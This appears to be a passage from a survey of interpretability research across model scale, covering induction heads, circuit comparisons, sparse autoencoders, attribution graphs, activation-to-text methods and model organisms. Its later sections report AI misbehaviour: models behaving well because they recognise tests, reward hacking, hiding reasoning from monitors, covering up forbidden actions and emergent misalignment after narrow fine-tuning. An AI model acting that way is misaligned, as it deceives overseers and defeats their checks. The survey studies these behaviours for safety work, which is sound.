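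How much a model depends on induction heads also varies with how it reaches its depth. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, October 2026) compares ordinary models with two alternatives. A grown model starts with few layers and copies some of them several times during training, and the copies then learn separately. A looped model passes its input through the same block of layers more than once. In the main comparison, the ordinary model had 3 billion parameters and 36 layers. The grown model reached the same depth, and the looped model reached it with 28 distinct layers. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

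The grown and looped models gained more from their context than the ordinary model did. With eight examples in the prompt, the grown model scored about 7 percentage points higher than the ordinary model on GSM8K, and the looped model scored only slightly higher. Both were worse than the ordinary model at predicting the first few tokens of a text, which accounts for part of their larger drop in loss between early and late tokens. The grown model also predicted later tokens better, with a lower loss than the ordinary model after roughly the 1,000th token, but the looped model's loss remained higher throughout.

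Kapl's team then repeated Yin and Steinhardt's ablations, including the exclusions, and the original result held in all three new models. Removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads had the larger effect on the token-loss difference. But when the team removed a larger share of the induction heads, both measures fell further in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one.

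The effect of removing heads also depended on a token's position in the text, which a single score based on the 500th token doesn't capture. The team removed 9% of heads and measured the loss at each position in texts of 4,096 tokens. The damage from removing function-vector heads soon levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing further into the text. In the grown and looped models, induction heads eventually became more important than function-vector heads for predicting later tokens, but in the ordinary model function-vector heads remained more important.

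The grown model's history suggests that it has so many strong induction heads because growth copied heads that had formed while the model was still small. Kapl and colleagues traced its 12 strongest induction heads back through the copying to only four heads in the original four-layer model. Ten of the 12 came from two of those four, which were already good induction heads before the first copying step.

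A scaling law fitted to growing models, such as the one from Chen's team, could therefore predict those models' loss accurately even if they rely on a different mix of attention heads than ordinary models of the same size.

### What carried over from the toy models

Researchers have found induction heads in models with billions of parameters, using the same test on repeated random tokens that Elhage's team first used on a two-layer model. The heads form early in training, at a point that depends on batch size and context length but apparently not on model size. Where researchers have tested directly for the two-step mechanism, they have found it, although GPT-2 may have a second way to produce the same behaviour.

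The claim that induction heads drive most in-context learning did not carry over to few-shot tasks. Olsson and colleagues found no other mechanism that might be responsible in a two-layer model without MLP blocks, but this argument weakens as models gain layers and heads. Olsson and colleagues recognised this risk, and wrote that the most plausible alternative to their hypothesis was other circuits that only larger models have room for. The evidence at larger scale covers only a few model families, and models of up to 7 billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt cite an earlier ablation study of a 66-billion-parameter model, but the first studies of this kind did not separate induction heads from function-vector heads.

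## Comparing circuits across random seeds, model sizes and training time

Induction heads are easy to recognise because one test on repeated random tokens works for transformers of any size. Most circuits combine several kinds of component and have no such test, so researchers have to decide what needs to match before they can say that a large model has the same circuit as a small one.

### Five ways for circuits to correspond

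*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five kinds of correspondence. The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers group cells by the genes they express, what they do, when they are active and what they connect to, even though nervous systems vary between individuals.

| Correspondence | What has to match | Example |
|---|---|---|
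| Functional | What the components do | Both models have heads that attend to the previous token |
| Developmental | When they appear in training | The heads appear after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | Their layer, or their relative depth | The heads are halfway through the layers |
| Relational | How they interact with other components | The heads supply information to induction heads |
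| Configurational | Their place in weight space or activation space | The heads' weights lie in the same region |

Trott treats shared function as the minimum requirement for calling two circuits the same. The other four can strengthen that claim, or describe how two circuits with the same function differ. For example, the Clock and Pizza networks both add correctly but combine their inputs differently.

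Trott argues that researchers will still need to generalise from old models even if automated tools can soon map the circuits of any new one, because they will need a theory to make sense of all those maps. The tools also cannot map a model that nobody has trained yet.

### Heads compared across random seeds

Trott tested the scheme on previous-token heads, which induction heads depend on, using nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. For a sentence of n tokens, a head's score is the average attention from each token to the one before it:

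R = (1/(n−1)) Σ_(i=2..n) A_(i,i−1)

In all four model sizes, the highest-scoring head began to specialise around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation across all 36 models. Larger models started slightly earlier, improved faster and reached higher scores. The heads' positions varied more. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest head was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

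The models do agree in timing, but it is easy to overstate how closely. The scores of two models of different sizes had an average correlation of 0.95 over training, but any two curves that start flat, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. Every model also used the same batch size, and Aoyama's formula for induction heads suggests that a different one would change the timing. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the study does not show that the models depend on them.

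Previous-token heads are simple and useful, so they may be more consistent than most heads. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared every head across seeds in 26 small architectures, the largest with 124 million parameters. They matched each head to whichever head in the same layer of another run had the most similar attention patterns. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, and the dip in the middle layers was larger in deeper models. The matching method may account for part of this dip. Heads in early layers resemble one another, so almost any of them will have a close match in another run, while heads in the middle layers are more distinctive.

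In the deeper models, switching to an optimiser with a different form of weight decay made heads more similar across seeds but barely changed how well the models predicted text. Two training recipes can therefore produce models that predict text about equally well but differ in how reproducible their circuits are.

### The indirect object circuit

The standard example of a circuit in a language model comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. For example, after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right next word is the indirect object, "Mary". The model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

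They worked backwards from the output with path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes to later components. The replacement values came from sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but remove the clue. The circuit they found has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and works in three main steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads supply similar information by another route.
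2. Subject-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

When all other heads were replaced by their average outputs, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference between the two names. The explanation also suggested a way to mislead the model. Adding a sentence that repeated "Mary" as well raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%.

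The account is still incomplete. Removing all the name-mover heads lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over. If the circuit contained everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have the same effect. But a search found sets of heads for which the results differed by as much as 87% of the original logit difference. Wang and colleagues also left the MLP blocks out of the circuit, although removing all of them except the first left the model unable to do the task. In a brief look at GPT-2 medium, they again found a few heads that directly affected the answer, but not all of them attended to the two names.

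### The same task across sizes and checkpoints

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) made a fuller comparison in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They tested Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on the indirect object task and three other simple tasks, using checkpoints from across 300 billion tokens of training. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

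Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of different sizes, at about the time the models learned the task or just before. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the task fastest, while the larger models, with 6.9 and 12 billion, learned it at a pace closer to that of the 160-million-parameter model.

The heads responsible for each step changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion, but the model's performance remained steady. Matching heads by position is therefore unreliable even between checkpoints of the same model.

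To see whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out the 160-million-parameter model's circuit at the end of training, then measured how much of the effect at each step of the algorithm passed through the expected kinds of head at other checkpoints and in larger models. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and they did not shift suddenly when individual heads changed roles. This is good evidence that the main steps carried over, although other mechanisms may also contribute.

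The 160-million-parameter model, however, had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, while larger models did. Heads that suppress repeated words lowered the score of the correct name in GPT-2 small but helped in Pythia by suppressing the wrong name. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. Their algorithms are not necessarily more complex, since a larger model can divide the same work among more heads.

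All the models came from one family, and even small ones could do the tasks. Tigges and colleagues think that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, could show different trends.

### A circuit in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla

Some abilities are missing in smaller models, which leaves no circuit to compare with the larger model's. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how Chinchilla chooses the letter of the right answer in MMLU questions. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 68%. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% when it had to choose a letter, about the same as guessing, but 32% when the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to the answer texts. The smaller model had some of the knowledge but could not match an answer to its letter.

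Out of 5,200 attention heads and MLP blocks, 45 accounted for 80% of the total direct boost to the correct letter. Replacing the outputs of all 45 with their outputs on another question shifted most of the model's performance to that question's answer. The most informative were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copy it.

Lieberum's team had less success explaining how these heads recognise the right letter. On ordinary questions, three dimensions of the heads' queries and keys were enough to preserve their effect, and seemed to encode "the nth item in a list". But when random capitals replaced A, B, C and D, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads therefore respond partly to an item's place in the list and partly to the familiar letters.

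The study shows that methods developed on small models can locate important components in a model over 500 times the size of GPT-2 small. It cannot show whether the mechanism carries over between model sizes, because the smaller Chinchilla models lack the ability to answer multiple-choice questions. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that they lack it because such questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently hard. If so, training a small model on more of these questions could make the comparison possible.

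### Consistent circuits that are not specific

Finding the same circuit for a task in two models means little if the circuit is not specific to that task. Li and Subramani raised this problem with ablations on six tasks, and also measured how consistently a circuit recurs across examples. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of components with the largest estimated effect. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of the examples, and "reuse" as the average share of an example's selected components that belong to that circuit.

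| Circuit made of | Finding method | Median reuse | Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Both methods use a signal passed backwards through the network to estimate the effect of patching each component. With either method, whole components recur from one example to the next but matter to nearly every task. Neurons are much more task-specific, but few of them recur across examples. In a preliminary test on one model, features from sparse autoencoders behaved much like neurons.

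The circuits lacked specificity mainly because tasks share components. With EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks shared an average of 56% of their combined components, while the circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared only 23%. The choice of method could therefore change a circuit more than the choice of task did. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Addition was a partial exception, because removing the components found only in its circuit destroyed 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% of the accuracy on other tasks.

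A 2024 study of GPT-2 medium found that the indirect object circuit shared 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects, and took this as a sign of a shared algorithm. But Li and Subramani found substantial overlap even between the circuits for addition and science questions, which weakens some earlier claims like this one. The 78% figure needs to be compared with the overlap between unrelated tasks. However, much of the overlap Li and Subramani found was in MLP blocks, so their result applies less directly to a comparison of heads alone.

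Tigges and colleagues also used EAP-IG to find circuits made of whole components, so their results on circuit size and on which components stay in a circuit may depend on the method. Their claim about the algorithm is better supported, because they tested what particular heads do and which later heads depend on them. However, those heads may also serve many other tasks.

### Different circuits for the same computation

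Low overlap between circuits can be just as misleading. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for one copying task, varying only how common the copied tokens were. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa, although the circuits looked specialised and those for rare tokens were larger. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Repeated searches produced different circuits even when the tokens were equally common.

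The tests could have missed a real difference, so the team also trained small transformers to follow two rules, which the models did using different components. The same tests detected the difference in these models. Low overlap alone is therefore weak evidence that two mechanisms differ, and researchers also need to check whether each circuit works on the other's inputs.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, used this kind of transfer test on variants of the same task, such as indirect object sentences with two or three people. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, only 43 had circuits that each worked on the other variant's prompts. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. None of the seven pairs of indirect object variants tested in GPT-2 small transferred both ways, so even the standard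 example of a circuit may be only one of several mechanisms for its task. Some of the failures may be small, because Rai's team counted any loss larger than measurement noise as a failure.

The team also mixed two unrelated tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. One circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on both about as well as separate circuits did, so a circuit can pass the usual faithfulness test while combining two mechanisms. The choice of prompts therefore matters when comparing models of different sizes, because a small and a large model could divide the same prompts between mechanisms differently. Researchers cannot move a circuit into a model with a different number of layers, but they could check whether circuits transfer between the same variants within each model.

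### Whether representations converge

Researchers can also compare models by the vectors they produce for the same inputs, without looking at the models' components. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that these representations become more alike as models grow, even when one model processes images and the other text. Huh, Cheung and colleagues suggest that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Trott notes that, if so, larger models might also converge on more similar mechanisms.

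The evidence depends on how researchers measure similarity. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how similar pairs of inputs are in one model with how similar the same pairs are in the other. A mutual nearest-neighbour score measures how many of an input's closest neighbours in one model are also among its closest neighbours in the other.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that model size alone can raise similarity scores. For unrelated random vectors with d dimensions, measured on n inputs, linear CKA is about d/(d + n). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 for vectors of 1,024 dimensions and 0.89 for vectors of 8,192. Real representations are not pure noise, so these figures only illustrate the bias. The nearest-neighbour score, using ten neighbours and the same number of inputs, averages about 1% for unrelated vectors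 of any width. Depth creates another bias, because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper models have more pairs of layers.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and texts many times and repeated the whole comparison, including the choice of the best layers. If τ is the score that only about 5% of shuffled comparisons exceed, the corrected score is

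s_corrected = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if τ is 0.5, but 0.56 if τ is 0.1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, their representations increasingly matched those of the vision models in which inputs are close together, but the trend was much weaker for how far apart inputs are. Gröger and colleagues present this as a refinement of the original hypothesis, because models with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours, but the reverse need not be true.

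*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, a September 2026 follow-up, points out that the contrast between local and global scores is still hard to interpret, because models might disagree about the large-scale arrangement of inputs or only about the distances within it. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives another reason for caution with CKA. Among language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, it reports a CKA score of 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for randomly initialised ones, which have learned nothing about the world.

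Similar representations do not guarantee similar circuits. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more alike across seeds than the attention heads that write to it, which suggests that different heads can produce a similar stream. But they measured the stream with CKA and the heads by comparing attention patterns, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

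## Methods developed on small models and applied to production models

A method can carry over from small models to large ones even when particular findings do not, as activation patching did in Lieberum's study of Chinchilla. Researchers have taken sparse autoencoders further, to a commercial model. Anthropic published results from applying them to a one-layer transformer in October 2023, and to Claude 3 Sonnet less than eight months later. Anyone with enough computing power can run the procedure on a large model, but it is harder to show that the output means what it seemed to mean in the small one.

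### Splitting activations into features

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Superposition could explain this. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so it cannot give each feature its own neuron. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) suggests that researchers could still recover the features by looking for a set of directions such that every activation vector is a sum of only a few of them.

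A sparse autoencoder is a small network that searches for such a set. It takes an activation vector x from the model under study and computes

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e) and x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The list f usually has many more entries than x. Each entry is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_d is that feature's direction. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, and λ sets its size.

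The penalty makes the features sparse but also makes their estimated strengths too low. Suppose a single feature of strength v accounts for x, and its direction has length 1. The loss is then (v − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = v − λ/2, or at f = 0 if that value is negative. With λ = 0.4, the autoencoder gives 0.8 for a strength of 1 and 0 for a strength of 0.1.

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used an autoencoder to split a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features. A rater scored neurons and features on a 14-point scale for how well an explanation fitted them. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12. The number of features depended on the size of the autoencoder, and no size was obviously the right one. As the researchers increased it from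 512 features to over 131,000, some features split. For example, one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three with narrower roles.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet. A team at OpenAI applied it to GPT-4 in the same year.

| Model | Activations reconstructed | Features in the dictionary | How the autoencoder stays sparse |
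|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer | 512 MLP neurons | 512 to 131,000 | Penalty |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Residual stream, middle layer | 1, 4 and 34 million | Penalty |
| GPT-4 | Residual stream | Up to 16 million | Fixed number of active features |

Training a large autoencoder takes a lot of compute, so both teams fitted scaling laws to the autoencoders themselves. Templeton's team trained small autoencoders with different numbers of features and training steps, found the best combination for each amount of compute, and extrapolated to choose the settings for the large ones. In the large autoencoders, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and strengthening that feature made the model mention the bridge in unrelated conversations.

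In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. Their autoencoder for GPT-4 keeps only the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero, which avoids the shrinkage in the example above. Its reconstruction error fell predictably as the number of features grew. The method carried over to larger models, but at the same k they needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as features were added.

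The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance in the model's activations unexplained. The largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could name all of them. About 65% of that autoencoder's features were "dead", meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

A more demanding test puts the reconstruction back into the model and measures the loss on text. With the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature autoencoder, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of its compute. Bushnaq (2024), in the forum post *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that the best autoencoders of the time usually did worse than this, even when inserted at a single layer. He complained that papers concealed the increase in loss by reporting it on the wrong scale.

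For example, suppose a model has a loss of 2.00, of which 1.80 is irreducible, and replacing a layer's output with an autoencoder's reconstruction raises the loss to 2.09. If deleting that output would raise the loss to 10, the autoencoder "recovers" almost 99% of the difference. But if reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6), as in Liu and Gore's theory, a model trained with about a tenth of the compute would also reach 2.09. Gao agreed with Bushnaq that loss should be converted into compute. Nanda replied that the right scaling curve is usually hard to find, and guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway.

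### Tracing a single answer

Autoencoder features describe what a model represents at one point, but not how it computes one representation from another. To study that computation, researchers use transcoders, which predict an MLP block's output from its input through a layer of sparse features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a version whose features can contribute to the output of every later MLP block. They then replaced all the MLP blocks with these features, and the top prediction of the resulting replacement model matched the original model's only about half the time.

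To study one prompt, the team corrects the replacement model so that it reproduces the original exactly. It records the difference at each layer and adds it back as an error term. It also fixes the attention patterns at the values they had on that prompt. Each feature's input is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. If feature s has strength a_s, its contribution to feature t is

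A_st = a_s w_st

where w_st is the strength of all the direct routes from s to t. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. The team prunes the weak ones and groups similar features by hand.

In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". It also showed a direct route from Dallas to Austin. To check the two-step route, the team replaced the Texas features in the original model with ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

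This intervention is important because the graph describes a replacement for the model, which could work differently from the model itself. But the intervention tests only one link in one prompt. Lindsey and Gurnee's team reported that the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs covered only part of what the model was doing. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, the graphs also don't explain why a head attends where it does. For an induction head, a graph could show the copied name but not the mechanism that found it.

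### Controls the early studies lacked

Large dictionaries have too many features for people to read, so researchers use language models to describe the features and score the descriptions, as in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. A good score shows that a description predicts when a feature is active, but not that the network learned the feature or uses it.

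Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) supplied a control for the first of these in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights and got interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. An untrained network has learned nothing, so its readable features must come from the text and the architecture. For example, different tokens still produce different activations, which is enough to create a feature that responds to one word. The study also found that features from trained models were more abstract, so the control casts doubt on the scores more than on every feature. A researcher who wants to show that a model has learned a concept needs to show that the untrained network lacks it.

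A related control keeps the model unchanged and restricts the autoencoder's training. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which the autoencoders' feature directions could barely move from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, so a high score on them doesn't establish that training found the right directions.

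In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, varying just the random seed. Only about 30% of the features were shared between seeds. This was surprising because Bricken and colleagues had found mostly similar features even in different small transformers. The two studies used different models, autoencoders and measures of similarity, so the drop cannot be attributed to scale alone. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features it uses. On this view, researchers can still use a dictionary to form hypotheses, but they cannot treat a missing feature as evidence that the model lacks the concept.

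In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They compared them with a baseline that needs less compute, a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the raw activations fitted to labelled examples. The baseline was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompt absent from its training data. A probe restricted to one autoencoder feature did much worse. A probe using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse than the baseline on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder seemed to discard information that the raw activations contained.

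One reply is that the comparison favours probes, which need labelled examples of something the researcher already suspects. An autoencoder needs no labels and may reveal something nobody thought to look for. DeepMind's team accepted that autoencoders could be useful for exploration but gave them a lower priority. By December 2025, the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

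*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also gives an example of what a simple tool can do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a single direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They needed only that direction and a test of its effect, not a dictionary of millions of features. The 8% figure is uncertain because the subtraction only partly solved the problem of test recognition and might have changed other behaviour too.

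### Back to neurons

Some researchers now doubt that autoencoders were necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found the image-model circuit that became the original example of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He now says that no later part of the network uses that combination. He also retrained the same type of image model with newer architectural features but no extra data or parameters, and the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. The neurons remained interpretable across a 300-fold range of model sizes, though small models used one neuron for many kinds of car and large models divided those kinds among separate neurons.

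For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary estimates from Qwen3-32B. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and finds that roughly 90% of these have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He offers the idea as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on the threshold below which he ignores activations and on what counts as one job.

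The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examines these claims more systematically. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised the loss by only 2.9%, according to the summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026). That post suggests that at least some of the work should apply to the leading companies' models, but notes that nobody outside those companies can check this while the architectures are secret.

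Part of the disagreement is about what makes a neuron readable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one neuron is active both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but for both the neuron promotes the token "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Adding one concept at a time is a weaker requirement than having one meaning everywhere, but it is enough for many purposes.

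If these results hold up, the problem that autoencoders were meant to solve was worse in the small, older models where researchers first noticed it. But researchers in 2023 did not have today's AI agents to test explanations of neurons, so nobody can yet say how much of the improvement comes from the networks rather than the tools. Running the 2026 methods on the one-layer transformer from 2023 would help separate the two.

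A readable neuron is not necessarily the best detector. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by their meaning and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. DeepMind's earlier comparison of autoencoders with probes had a similar result.

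### Translating activations into text

Another approach uses a language model instead of a dictionary to describe an activation in words. Researchers trained earlier systems, such as *LatentQA*, on activations paired with questions and answers, so they could use only activations whose contents they knew or could guess. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train without those answers.

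They use two modified copies of the model under study. One receives an activation h and writes a description z. The other reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation as ĥ. Training rewards the writer for descriptions that give a small error ‖h − ĥ‖². The team reports the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²)/(average ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The two copies first practised on summaries of text written by another model, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to 0.6 to 0.8.

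This objective does not require the description to be true, or even readable. The practice summaries and a penalty for drifting from normal language keep it readable, but descriptions often contain false details. For example, when a text mentions a dynasty, the description may name a king who does not appear in the text. Naming the wrong king from the right dynasty may barely affect the reconstruction, so training may do little to correct the error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes and for claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens, which are more likely to be correct.

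The researchers also checked the descriptions in other ways. Lindsey and Gurnee's team had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme before writing the line that ended with it, and the new method gave the same result for Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the model's activation at the end of a line finishing "grab it" already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then switched rhymes about half the time. This is causal evidence that the description identified something the model used, though the failures suggest that the plan is partly stored elsewhere or that the translation is imperfect.

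The method proved useful before the release of Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, which led the team to faulty training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers. The descriptions also suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. Nobody can observe such a belief directly, so the team checked whether signs of it in the descriptions varied as expected. They appeared more often in tests than in real use, and less often after the team made the tests more realistic.

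Unlike the first sparse autoencoders, this method was developed on production models, and versions for open models came later. Researchers still need the kinds of control that earlier methods lacked. A capable language model writes the text and may therefore fill gaps with plausible guesses. Readable prose makes those guesses harder to spot than a badly labelled feature.

### Monitoring without a complete explanation

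*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes how Anthropic's team moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely. That had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was proving tractable. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Safety work also needed these methods more urgently. Developers often look for misbehaviour by reading what a model writes while it reasons, but models are getting better at reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and cites a similar concern from OpenAI about GPT-6 Astra. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators wanted to know what the models had been representing at the time.

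A monitor can help with this without explaining the whole model. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that use a model's internal activity to detect, in real time, when it is gaming its reward instead of doing the task. Such a probe can be useful if it catches cases that a reader of the model's output would miss, but it cannot rule out misbehaviour if it misses some cases. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that read internal activity, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

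## Small-model and partial-training experiments on unwanted behaviour

Researchers cannot easily test a monitor or a remedy without a model that they know misbehaves. So they train some models, called "model organisms", to have an unwanted trait, such as deceiving users, and compare them with matched models that lack it. They can also vary the training to find out what causes the trait, and then try to remove the trait.

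To be useful, a finding from a model organism has to hold for larger models and for models that nobody deliberately trained to have the unwanted trait. In this second group, the trait must arise for similar reasons and respond to the same treatment.

### Bad behaviour from narrow training

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the apparent intent behind the code mattered as well as its content. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the test. It was 20% on eight questions Betley's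 team had selected and 6% on 48 they had registered in advance.

Later that year, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. They trained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports instead of code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced it in GPT-4o by training on incorrect advice in eight fields (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). A version of GPT-4o without safety training was about as susceptible.

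### Susceptibility and model size

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. They counted a model as misaligned only if its insecure-code version completed 240 unfinished sentences significantly worse than its secure-code version. GPT-4o met this criterion. Only two open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, met it with both random seeds. Three others met it with one seed, and seven with neither. Model size correlated with the severity of misalignment at 0.67, mainly because of the largest models.

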